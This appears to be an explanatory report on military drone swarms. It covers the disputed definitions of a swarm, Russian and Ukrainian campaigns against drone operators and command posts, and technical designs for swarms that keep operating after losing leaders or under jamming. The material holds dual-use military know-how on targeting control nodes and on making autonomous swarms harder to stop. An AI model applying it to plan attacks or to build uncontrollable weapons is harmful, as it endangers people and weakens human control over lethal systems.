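# Drone Swarms Built to Survive the Loss of Command: Decapitation Resistance, Command Concealment and Human Control

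## What a drone swarm is and how it can be commanded

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that coordinate with one another to carry out a shared task. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the idea to two sources. The first is the behaviour of animals such as ants and starlings, which follow simple rules and react to their neighbours, and together achieve things that no single animal could. The second is a military tactic, far older than robots, in which several units converge on a target from different directions. Armed forces want robotic swarms because many cheap machines can search a wide area or saturate an air defence, and because a group that divides up its own work needs fewer people to fly it.

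### Operators, links and jamming

Most military drones still depend on a human operator at a ground station, which may be a vehicle full of screens or only a hand controller and goggles. A radio link carries commands to the drone and returns video and flight data. Distance and terrain weaken that link. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast noted that high-definition video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres. Units therefore use other drones or ground vehicles as relays to pass the signal on. Some groups also have a lead drone, from which the others take their position or tasks. The operator, station, relay and lead drone are all control nodes, meaning people or machines that others depend on for orders or coordination.

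An enemy can cut the control link without a physical attack by jamming it, which means transmitting noise on the receiver's frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Jamming also works against satellite navigation such as GPS, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A cable avoids jamming, but Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, pointed out in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the fibre-optic lines behind some ground robots can snap or be cut.

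The remaining option is to move decisions from the operator to the drone, and designers differ on which decisions to move. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans collision-free routes, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

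InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm in which the company Auterion automated the final approach to a target. The operator selected five spots on an old British tank on the lead drone's camera feed and pressed a button. Five quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on a different spot. They needed no commands during that flight, so a jammer on the control link would have had nothing to interrupt.

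Coordination between drones can also move on board. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that drones coordinating over short distances are less vulnerable to interference. Radio power falls with the square of distance in open air, so a signal from 100 metres away arrives 10,000 times stronger than one from an identical transmitter 10 kilometres away, and a jammer needs far more power to drown it out. The drones are still not immune, since the links inside a swarm are usually radio links too.

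### What gets called a swarm

People apply the word to at least four different arrangements:

- Many drones with one pilot each. The drones may arrive together, but any coordination happens between the pilots. The loss of one pilot costs the group one drone.
- A pre-programmed formation. Each drone follows a route that someone wrote beforehand. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show in which an external computer commanded every one of them, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that such displays count as swarming.
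- Followers tied to a lead drone. The group can respond to events, but only through its leader, which makes that aircraft worth shooting at.
- Drones that coordinate among themselves. They exchange information, divide up the work and can divide it again when one of them falls.

A defender looking at a radar screen may be unable to tell a swarm from a large salvo. Reporters covering the war in Ukraine routinely describe Russia's mass raids with Shahed attack drones as swarms. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis by Artem Veselov for a Ukrainian defence outlet, treats them as large salvos, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets among themselves in flight. A successful attack by many drones is not necessarily a swarm either. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to strike Russian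 bomber bases thousands of kilometres from the front. RUSI calls that attack "swarm-like". Militarnyi attributes its effect to eighteen months of planning, while The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, attributes it to heavy human direction.

Surviving the loss of an operator is also a poor test of swarming, because a pre-programmed salvo can do it. Drones on fixed routes need no orders after launch, so killing the person who launched them does not stop them, but they cannot adapt to what they meet. It is harder to engineer a group that can still adapt after losing its operator.

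### The dispute over whether true swarms exist

The term "drone swarm" has no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's working definition covers systems of several robots in which "robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". It sets no minimum number, so in theory two robots are enough, although some of the experts they cite wanted at least forty. The robots may be identical or different. A human may give the orders, and a lead drone may assign the tasks. Even with a definition this broad, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no military swarm in operational use in 2020.

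Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, set a much stricter standard. They take it from distributed systems, the branch of computing concerned with keeping many machines in agreement while some of them fail. On their account, a true swarm keeps one shared picture of the situation, decides jointly what to do next and has no central controller or designated leader. Their example is a battle between two groups of 500 drones. The Blue drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each picks a nearby enemy for itself. Only the Red drones count as a swarm, because they assess the situation together and assign one drone to each target, and they continue to do so over short-range connections while the enemy jams their links to headquarters. Bates and Quick wrote that, by this standard, they had "seen no evidence of true drone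 swarming, anywhere".

Thirteen months later, the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, published the opposite conclusion. The line beneath the headline of Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, reads "Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems", but the article itself mostly uses the term "coordinated autonomy". Linked drones share what they see, and software helps work out which drone is best placed to continue, given its location, payload and chances of survival. An operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage.

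Both articles come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Bates runs a startup that licenses distributed-systems software to the national security market, and she and Quick say the Pentagon has failed to ask for such software. Fink is co-founder and president of Swarmer, according to The Org's *Alex Fink*. Swarmer makes the Ukrainian software that the think tank's article uses as evidence.

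Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The flight that Fink and Westlake describe is a swarm by the UNIDIR definition. Bates and Quick would call it a swarm only if it had no central controller, whether or not a human was involved. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, would not call it a swarm, because he excludes any system in which a human confirms the target, however well the drones share the work. Rozouvan (2026), in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, reported his view that swarming means software coordinating several drones to strike "without operator involvement", and that such software is "not combat proven yet". A drone group can pass either Pavlenko's test or Bates and Quick's while failing the other.

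The analyst Zachary Kallenborn defines a swarm broadly, as drones that have the same objective and autonomously share information that affects their actions. Using this definition, his *Swarming Drones* dates the first use of a swarm in combat to Israel in May 2021. Loose use of the term also leads to conflicting claims about whether Russia has swarms. An expert quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026) described as swarm technology Russian drones that change route in flight using a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the rest. Pavlenko knows that some Russian munitions carry mesh radios but denies that Russia has a swarming capability.

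The accounts agree more on the facts than their headlines suggest. Cherevko described a night operation in which three drones using Swarmer's software attacked a Russian position. The operator set the search area and gave the order to attack once the drones had found a target. One drone scouted and plotted the route, and the others timed the release of their bombs. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and tests had reached 25. Militarnyi sees "elements of real swarm behavior" in this, but only at a tactical scale. RUSI prefers the label "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" and finds no swarm use on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

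Small groups of drones do coordinate parts of an attack in combat, but nobody has shown hundreds of drones doing so. Swarmer counts more than 100,000 missions supported by its software, but a mission flown with it is not necessarily a swarm attack. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, spoke to the company and found clear progress, but nobody was willing to predict when the larger shift would arrive. More important for the study of command, Cherevko does not report what the other two drones would have done if the enemy had shot down the scout. Militarnyi says the system reacts to losses but gives no trial or combat record showing how well.

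UNIDIR's broad definition is more useful for examining that gap because it covers groups with and without a lead drone. Researchers can therefore compare how losing a control node affects each type.

### Centralized, hierarchical, consensus and emergent command

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, gave the standard account of how such groups can be organised. His *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) arranges four models from most to least centralised.

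Under centralized control, every drone reports to one planner, which tasks each drone individually. Air traffic control works roughly this way, since controllers see all the aircraft and tell each pilot when to land. Ukraine's cargo system comes close, because one piece of software plans the routes for the whole group.

Hierarchical control puts layers between the top controller and the individual units. Scharre's example comes from software agents built to play strategy games. Squad-level agents handled the tactics of a few units each, agents above them moved the squads, and a top layer made larger decisions, such as when to attack.

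In coordination by consensus, the drones exchange messages until they agree on a choice, by a vote or an auction. Suppose three drones spot the same vehicle. Each calculates a bid from its distance, battery and payload and broadcasts it. The drone with the lowest bid goes to the vehicle, and the other two carry on searching. Radio traffic can grow much faster than the swarm. If every drone reports to every other, three drones send 6 messages a round, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900. Swarmer's drones have overloaded their own network by exchanging too much information, and Kallenborn regards the capacity to manage such exchanges as the main limit on the size of a swarm.

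Emergent coordination needs no messages between drones. Each drone can watch its neighbours and adjust to them, much as starlings turn together without an order by following the birds nearest to them. According to The Cipher Brief, Hungarian researchers have used similar flocking rules to design a 100-drone swarm with no central controller. Scharre considers a swarm that coordinates without messages immune to direct jamming of its communications, because its members send no signals to each other.

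These models can coexist in one operation. Drones might avoid each other by flocking rules, divide targets by auction and take their overall goal from a person. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli stress that robotic swarms, unlike flocks of birds, work at the direction of human decision makers. This remains true of decentralized swarms, but the orders take a different form. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 micro-drones released from military aircraft, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone. Because the drones work out their own paths in the air, planners had to get used to assigning the swarm a box of airspace instead.

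Each step away from central control makes a swarm more resilient but has a drawback. A central planner can reach a good-enough plan quickly, but it needs plenty of bandwidth, and its loss can cripple the group. A decentralized swarm has no such single point of failure, but Scharre warns that its specific actions may be hard to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared control architectures on resilience, predictability, speed, sophistication and the operator's ability to intervene, and no design was best on all five. They relied on analysis and expert interviews, not measurements, but the main tradeoff is clear. The designs that depend least on a controller tend to leave the operator less able to intervene.

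Jamming makes that tension worse. A swarm can keep working through a jammed link because it does not need further messages from its operator, but the jamming can also block an order to stop. This leaves open whether a commander can still stop the swarm and who is responsible for what it does.

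## What it means to decapitate a drone force

Decapitation means disabling a force by removing its control nodes instead of wearing down its numbers. In a drone force, most of those nodes are ordinary soldiers: the pilots, the crew members beside them, and the staff at the command posts that assign their targets. Their antennas and relays are also control nodes. An attacker who destroys enough of these nodes leaves the enemy with working drones but nobody to direct them.

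### Attrition, jamming, deception and decapitation

An attacker can also stop a drone force in other ways. How quickly the force recovers depends largely on what the attack leaves intact.

| Attack | What it takes away | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Drones and equipment, in bulk | Operators, command posts and links, ready for the next delivery of drones |
| Jamming | The link, until the jammer stops or the victim finds another route | Operators and drones |
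| Capture or deception of a control node | Trustworthy orders and information | People, drones and links, which now serve the attacker |
| Decapitation | Operators, command posts, relays or lead drones | The other drones, along with any ability they have to carry on alone |

In February 2026, Russian drone units in Ukraine lost a communications link but kept their operators and drones. The units had fitted drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and were striking vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine. Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, assessed in *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was already weakening long-range strikes but was unlikely to halt those closer to the front. Russian forces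 were looking for a substitute for Starlink.

The line between decapitation and attrition is not always clear. When each drone has its own pilot, killing one pilot stops one crew and leaves the others flying, which is attrition of people instead of machines. Full decapitation requires destroying a node that others depend on, such as a command post that directs twenty crews. Most of the attacks in Ukraine that people call decapitation fall between the two.

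### Scarce pilots and cheap drones

Drones are cheap and easy to produce, which allowed Ukraine to deploy them widely, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from a Warsaw research institute. Skilled pilots are scarcer, and a Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said that, unlike drones, they are not easy to replace.

*Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, describes how one Russian army organised its drone crews. One group had an authorised strength of 293 people and an allocation of 560 drones a day, or nearly two per person. At that rate, a crew of three would use about 170 drones a month. These are Russian planning figures, and actual use may have been lower. Even so, shooting down one drone deprives such a crew of a few hours' supply, while killing the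 crew leaves a month's supply with no one to fly it.

Russia is short of pilots too. Its drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, had about 87,000 personnel at the end of 2025 and planned to reach 165,000 a year later. A second FPRI study, *Inside Rubicon* (2026), found that the branch was missing its monthly recruitment quotas.

### Russia's Rubicon centre

That second study is the most detailed public account of Rubicon, the Russian organisation best known for hunting drone operators. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov founded it on 2 August 2024. Until then, volunteer groups had produced many of Russia's drone innovations, and their methods had spread unevenly through the army. Rubicon brought research, purchasing, training and combat units together under the defence ministry. It paid its members about as much as special forces soldiers earned and could take drone teams from ordinary units.

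According to FPRI, it grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 in the spring of 2026, with an authorised strength of 9,000. Over 1,000 of the 5,000 worked in headquarters, research, training and support. The number of combat detachments rose from eight to 17, and the standard detachment grew on paper from 149 people to 474. A larger detachment has its own reconnaissance, strike, communications and counter-drone teams, so it can operate more independently.

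In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (RUSI, 2026), Sidharth Kaushal and Sam Cranny-Evans used a database of recorded strikes to work out what Rubicon attacks near the front. They found that the most important targets were drones and drone teams, drone-detection radars, electronic warfare equipment, communications equipment and supply routes. Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* adds that Rubicon had become precise enough to hit individual antennas and Starlink terminals. Such a strike can ground a drone crew without injuring anyone in it.

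Russian doctrine has long included attacks on command. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a 2018 study that lists destroying command posts among the traditional tasks of Russian artillery. In Ukraine, Russian forces have extended these attacks to crews of three or four soldiers.

### What Rubicon claims and what others found

Rubicon publishes videos of its strikes. The Kyiv Independent counted 31 in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. The newspaper could not verify them all and warned that armies exaggerate the effectiveness of their weapons. Rubicon claimed that in March 2026 it beat its November record by more than 40% and hit 5.7 times as many targets as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026). Its staff grew about 3.4 times over roughly the same year, which would account for much of the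 increase. The totals also include trucks, drones and other equipment, and do not show how many operators Rubicon killed.

The most quoted figure about operators comes from a September 2025 report by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. It quoted Rob Lee, an FPRI analyst, as saying that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing "up to 70 percent" of its drone operators in one location within a week. Later accounts dropped the qualifications. *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gave the loss as 70%, without naming a source. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cited RFE/RL but wrote that Rubicon had destroyed 70% of the "drone units" in a brigade, which is a different claim. All three versions rest on one brigade's account of one week. The figure is believable as an extreme case, but it doesn't show Rubicon's usual effect.

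A second commander, who led a battalion of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade near Kostiantynivka in Donetsk Oblast, described a similar week to CNN in August 2025. He said the battalion had lost most of its communications gear, antennas, vehicles and drone launch sites. He did not list any losses of people, so the battalion may have kept most of its pilots while losing the means to use them.

Independent analysts agree that Rubicon did serious damage. FPRI credits Rubicon's detachments with a key role in Russia's recapture of Ukrainian-held territory in Kursk Oblast. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon, because the brigades could no longer hold positions once supplies stopped reaching their infantry and drone crews. ISW found that the wider Russian campaign against roads, vehicles and operator positions opened gaps in Ukraine's drone defences that let small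 groups of Russian infantry infiltrate.

None of these analysts found a decisive result. FPRI noted that in the autumn of 2025 Russia concentrated its elite drone units around Pokrovsk, where about 1,700 drone crews were operating, and still achieved no breakthrough. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans similarly judged that Russian precision strikes in general can suppress Ukrainian forces, but that Russia struggles to turn this into a major advance.

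It is also difficult to say how much of the damage came from decapitation, because Rubicon attacked supply routes and operators together. A crew stops flying whether it runs out of batteries or loses its pilot, and an observer across the front line would see no difference.

### Ukrainian strikes on Russian drone command

Mariia Berlinska, a Ukrainian military volunteer and drone specialist, called for an "Anti-Rubicon" unit to hunt Russian crews in return, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine must build "anti-Rubicon" hunter units to target elite Russian drone crews* (2025) reported. Ukraine has since claimed a series of strikes on Rubicon and on Russian drone command more widely:

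- In August 2025 Ukrainian forces hit a Rubicon command post and a large ammunition depot in the Donetsk region. Berlinska warned that the organisation remained a threat.
- Later that year a drone strike destroyed a Rubicon headquarters in occupied Avdiivka, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, whose statement appears in a CNN report carried by the local station KEYT.
- In March 2026 Ukrainian special operations forces attacked Rubicon positions in two occupied regions. On 18 March they struck a base and a coordination centre that supported it. On the night of 16–17 April they hit a logistics base at Manhush, near Mariupol, as Euromaidan Press reported.
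- On 8 November 2026 Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Forces Strike Four Russian Drone Command Posts* (2026) relayed a General Staff report of strikes on four posts, one of them Rubicon's, in the occupied city of Berdiansk. Ukraine was still assessing Russian losses.

Some of these strikes hit supplies rather than command. The Manhush base handled supplies, and *Ukraine Confirms Total Destruction of Russia's Rubikon Drone Storage Near Volnovakha*, from the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a strike on a warehouse. Such losses can be severe, but new deliveries replace what was destroyed.

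Ukrainian units have also attacked the crews that launch Shahed drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026). Such an attack can prevent a crew's next salvo, but it cannot stop drones already in the air.

The claims of success come from the Ukrainian side, and some are clearly too strong. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rips through Russia's elite Rubikon drone lab* reported that Ukrainian forces had "dismantled" the centre, but Rubicon was still fighting in December 2026. A Ukrainian air defence officer interviewed by Kulish (2026), in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit*, blamed its arrival at the border for a surge of drone attacks on Kharkiv. Rubicon also claimed its record month in March 2026, while Ukraine was striking its bases. The strikes may still have had an effect, since Rubicon might have done more without them. But its detachments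 serve with different army groups along the front, so the loss of one command post would not ground the other detachments.

Rubicon has also survived a peaceful change of leadership. Its commander, Colonel Sergei Budnikov, moved to another drone brigade and took about 600 people with him, and a successor replaced him. FPRI saw the move as a sign that Rubicon might lose its central role, but not that its units had stopped working. This suggests that the organisation does not depend on one man, but it is weak evidence about decapitation because a planned handover is much easier to absorb than a missile strike.

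Analysts disagree about whether Rubicon's structure makes it vulnerable. Jamestown's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026) argues that centralisation created weak points, which Ukraine exploits by striking critical nodes and organising itself more flexibly. Kulish instead describes Rubicon as a horizontal structure that links front-line operators, enthusiasts and small workshops. Both descriptions can be accurate if funding and doctrine come from the centre while crews and workshops adapt locally. In that case, a strike on headquarters would slow Rubicon's development more than it would slow its daily attacks.

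Independent drone units give an enemy fewer valuable headquarters to destroy, but they find it harder to respond to a coordinated campaign. Bob Tollast, whose views appear in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025), credited Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units with great success while Russia had no advanced drone organisation of its own. He argued that Ukraine needed a clear, centralised plan against Rubicon.

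### Chinese writing on paralysing an enemy's command

Chinese military writers have developed a general theory of this kind of attack. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), written for the US research organisation RAND, is the standard English-language study. It draws on textbooks, journals and official papers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Chinese writers describe modern war as a contest between "operational systems", the combined networks of command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support with which each side fights. A side can win by paralysing the other's system without annihilating its troops.

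The writers drew this lesson largely from the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999. In their reading, US-led forces paralysed Yugoslavia's system in the Kosovo War while much of its army survived. More generally, the writers argued that one plus one makes more than two in a well-connected system, because each part makes the others more useful, and that damage to the connections can bring the sum below two.

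Engstrom found four types of target in this literature, in rough order of importance:

1. The flow of information. Attacks on data links and key network sites leave parts of the system isolated and unable to respond.
2. The system's essential elements, which probably include command, reconnaissance and firepower.
3. The physical network of nodes behind those elements. This takes many successful precision strikes across a wide area.
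4. The timing of operations. If an attacker destroys a weapon just before it receives its orders, the enemy must notice the loss, find a substitute and begin the cycle again.

Only part of this is decapitation as defined here. The list begins with links rather than commanders, and the fourth type of attack can work while every commander is alive and in contact. Applying the theory also requires good intelligence, because planners must know which losses would affect the whole system.

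*Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, published by the US Army's training command (TRADOC) in June 2025, gives a newer reading that more plainly puts command first among the targets. The PLA would first disable command posts and headquarters by physical, electronic or cyber attack, then target advanced weapons, then support, and finally morale. Briefing slides from the US National Defense University describe the aim as fragmenting the enemy's system into isolated parts and disorienting its leaders. Another set of slides from the university adds the condition that the attacker's own system must keep functioning, and notes that the PLA is developing a related concept of "multi-domain integrated joint ops".

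These are American interpretations of Chinese plans, and Engstrom stressed that many of the capabilities were still aspirations. None includes results from combat. Ukraine remains better evidence of what happens to a drone force under such an attack.

### Whether the losses stopped Ukrainian drone units

The evidence suggests that Rubicon degraded particular units for a time but did not stop the Ukrainian drone force. Late in 2025 the Kyiv Independent wrote that Ukraine had in effect lost its advantage in drones. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 ISW judged that Ukrainian drone innovations had shifted the battlefield advantage in Ukraine's favour. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* reports a Ukrainian drone commander's claim that drone-inflicted losses had exceeded Russian replacements by at least 8,776 soldiers since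 the start of winter. The commander is an interested party, but the figure would not be plausible if the drone force had lost its pilots.

Skilled pilots had not disappeared either. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, 'Ace' Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks*, wrote in June that probably no army had ever faced as many as Russia was then facing in southern Ukraine.

The recovery of the whole force doesn't show that any one brigade recovered. Ukraine could move experienced crews to a threatened sector while the original unit remained weak for months. It had also taken many of the best pilots from ordinary brigades to build its own elite drone units, which FPRI says left those brigades weaker, at least temporarily. A brigade might therefore carry out fewer drone strikes because Rubicon killed its pilots, because Ukraine transferred them, or because supplies ran out. Researchers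 would need monthly figures for each brigade's operators, sorties and replacements to separate these causes, and neither army has a reason to publish them during the war.

The larger limit is that both sides fought mainly with piloted drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans mention Rubicon using "swarms", but they mean coordinated attacks by enough drones to overwhelm defences, not drones that divide the work among themselves. The campaign therefore shows how an organisation of people copes with losing pilots, but not how a swarm would behave.

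Linking drones into a swarm can make a force easier or harder to decapitate. If thirty pilots fly one drone each and the enemy kills three pilots, twenty-seven drones can still fight. If three operators direct ten linked drones each, the same three deaths leave all thirty drones without a human directing them. A swarm that depends on its operators is therefore far easier to decapitate than the piloted force. If the drones can coordinate alone, all thirty may carry on with the attack, even if a surviving commander would want to call it off.

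## How a swarm can keep working after losing its command

Decapitation resistance is the degree to which a swarm still performs its task after losing control nodes. It varies with the task, so a swarm that loses its lead drone may keep searching a forest but fail to time a joint attack. To measure it, a tester could run the same mission three times: with no losses, after removing some drones at random, and after removing the same number of control nodes. If the swarm does much worse after losing control nodes than after losing random drones, it depends heavily on its command.

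Other properties can look like decapitation resistance:

- Redundancy means having more drones than the task needs. Spare drones are of little use if they all take orders from the one that the enemy shot down.
- Tolerance of random losses is the ability to cope with engine failures, flat batteries and stray fire. Accidents strike members regardless of their role, while an enemy who can identify the leader will aim at it.
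- Autonomy in choosing targets concerns which decisions the machines make. An unarmed cargo swarm may carry on after losing its lead drone, and a single drone can pick its own target without belonging to a swarm.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which examines machines that learn to cooperate by trial and error, uses "robustness" for staying stable under a shock and "resilience" for recovering from one. It warns that systems tuned in ideal simulations often lack both under real-world conditions. A swarm is robust if it flies on undisturbed after losing its leader, and resilient if it stops for twenty seconds, finds a new leader and resumes. In the middle of an attack, though, twenty seconds may be too long.

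### Ten drones and one loss

The damage from losing one drone depends on how the drones connect. Ten drones could, for example, form a star, a two-tier hierarchy or a full mesh. In a star, one hub links to the other nine, which have no links among themselves. In a two-tier hierarchy, a top leader links to three group leaders, and each group leader links to two followers. In a full mesh, every drone links to every other.

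| Arrangement | Links | Largest connected group after one random loss (average) | Largest connected group after the loss of the most important drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Two-tier hierarchy | 9 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Full mesh | 45 | 9 | 9 |

A random loss hits the hub of the star one time in ten. The other nine times, nine drones remain connected, which is why the average is as high as 8.2. A test with only random losses would therefore make the star look almost as good as the mesh. But an enemy who knows which drone is the hub hits it every time and leaves nine isolated drones.

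The hierarchy does slightly worse than the star against accidents, because losing any of four drones cuts off others. It does better against a targeted attack, because losing the top leader leaves three groups of three that can each keep working. The mesh loses only the drone the enemy destroys, but it needs five times as many links. Real drones can reach only those within radio range, so a drone that bridges two clusters may be as valuable a target as a hub.

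Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality-Based Dynamic Topology Optimization for Enhancing Aerial-Marine Swarm Resilience*, describe a similar contrast in larger networks. In their model, random and targeted attacks do comparable damage when links are randomly distributed among members. When a few members have most of the links, the damage depends on the network's shape.

Nine drones that can all communicate with one another still need a way to decide what to do next.

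### Four ways to carry on without the leader

The simplest method is to name successors. Planners rank the drones before launch, and when the leader falls silent, the next on the list takes over. The handover needs little radio traffic, provided that the successor already has an up-to-date copy of the plan. It is hard to tell when the leader has been lost, because a leader behind a hill or under jamming is as silent as a destroyed one. If a successor takes over too early, the swarm has two leaders. An enemy who learns the order of succession can also target each leader in turn, which is one reason to hide who leads.

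A swarm can elect a new leader instead of following a fixed list of successors. The surviving drones compare something such as battery charge or position and choose a leader by a rule they all share. Any survivor with the necessary equipment can take the role. But the drones have to exchange messages before they have a leader, and an enemy who can spot each new leader can force one election after another.

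With majority agreement, no drone has authority over the rest. A proposal takes effect only when more than half of the members accept it, so losing any one drone removes only one vote. Before launch, designers fix the composition rule, which turns individual drones' readings or votes into a single group action. This rule can matter as much as the drones' sensors. If three of ten drones report a vehicle, a swarm that requires a majority does nothing, while one that requires only two sightings sends drones to the spot.

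A swarm that follows local rules needs no leader or vote. Each drone responds to its neighbours, as in the emergent coordination that Scharre described, so no drone has a role that another must take over if it is lost. This makes the swarm hard to decapitate but also hard to redirect, because a commander with a new task has no lead drone to pass it on and must either reach the drones directly or rely on each one to relay the change.

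Designers can combine these methods, for example by having a swarm elect its leader by majority vote and use local rules to avoid collisions. None of the methods replaces the judgment of a human commander. A drone elected leader can divide up a search area, but whether it may start an attack depends on what people authorised before launch.

### When the swarm splits

Suppose terrain or jamming splits the ten drones into groups of six and four that cannot communicate with each other. If every decision needs a majority of the original ten, the group of six can carry on, but the group of four cannot decide anything and might circle or fly home, depending on their design. Two separate groups can never both have six of the ten votes, so the swarm cannot adopt two conflicting plans.

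This protection can prevent working drones from making decisions. A swarm of ten can lose four drones and still make decisions, but if the enemy destroys a fifth, the remaining five cannot, even though they can fly and hear one another. The same happens to both halves if the swarm splits into two groups of five.

Designers can avoid the deadlock by requiring a majority of only the drones still in contact with each other. The group of six then needs four votes and the group of four needs three, so both can act. But their actions may conflict, for instance if both send drones to the same target or one abandons a task the other continues. A recall order that reaches only one group creates the same kind of conflict.

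### When members send false messages

A captured, hacked or faulty drone may keep transmitting after it has stopped being trustworthy, and can even send different messages to different members of the swarm. A textbook result in distributed computing shows that a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members send false messages. A group of *n* members can tolerate *f* such members only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so a swarm of ten drones can tolerate at most three.

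In a swarm of ten drones, three untrustworthy ones might send nothing, so the others cannot count on receiving more than seven messages. But the three silent drones might instead be trustworthy ones with bad links, in which case three of the seven messages could be false. The four true messages would still outnumber them. With four untrustworthy drones, the others could count on only six messages, and a majority of those, four, might be false.

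This limit applies when delays are unpredictable. Reliable timing and digital signatures can relax it, although a captured drone may still hold a valid signing key. Agreement also does not make a decision correct, because ten uncompromised drones with the same recognition software can all mistake the same tractor for a tank.

Hostile drones can mislead a leaderless swarm by how they move, even if its members exchange no messages and so have no votes to falsify. Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020), in *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, simulated a swarm that guards a target by circling it. Each guard steers partly by its nearest neighbour and cannot tell whether that neighbour belongs to the swarm. The hostile drones joined the circle and tried to open a gap in the perimeter by herding the guards together.

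The researchers tested 3,024 combinations of settings three times each, with 8 to 64 guards and two to eight intruders, and recorded the largest gap as a share of the circle. Two intruders opened 23.54% of the perimeter against 8 guards, but only 6.53% against 64. Eight intruders raised the latter figure only to 7.81%. Against small swarms, fewer intruders did better because they could move further apart.

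The larger swarm's advantage may partly reflect closer spacing. Eight evenly spaced guards are 12.5% of the circle apart, while 64 are about 1.6% apart. The intruders stretched the gap to about twice the normal spacing in the small swarm and about four times the normal spacing in the large one.

Whether intruders could open a gap depended more on the swarm's design than on its size. The guards followed two movement rules, and under one balance between those rules the intruders never opened a gap. Under the other three balances, they opened between 16% and 19% on average. The intruders' rules were slightly adapted from the guards' rules, so the experiment assumes an enemy who knows how the swarm moves. It shows that a swarm without a leader can still have weak points, but the percentages apply only to this swarm.

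### Simulated recovery from lost drones

Most simulations of recovery model how the surviving drones can restore a network or a service. In *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with a drone network that heavy losses had split into separate pieces. The survivors had to move until they were all connected again. Some older methods send a neighbour to replace each lost drone, which can set off a chain of further moves. Others send every survivor to a meeting point, so the repair lasts until the most distant drone arrives.

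Lin and colleagues instead trained a neural network to give each surviving drone its own destination, which shortened the recovery time by 75.4%. But all the drones in the simulation are identical, and a satellite tracks them and broadcasts which ones have been lost. The simulation never removes this satellite, even though it is itself a control node.

The same difficulty appears in *Resilient Topology-Aware Coordination for Dynamic 3D UAV Networks under Node Failure* (Lai, 2026). Lai simulated four drones serving as flying mobile-phone masts alongside a ground station. After random drone failures, the survivors restored more than 90% of the earlier coverage within 15 time steps. In a dense city, they shared the service more evenly among users than the full group had, because fewer transmitters interfered with each other. The ground station kept a control link to every drone throughout, and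 Lai assumed it would never fail, so the result shows how well a group can replace lost members while its centre survives.

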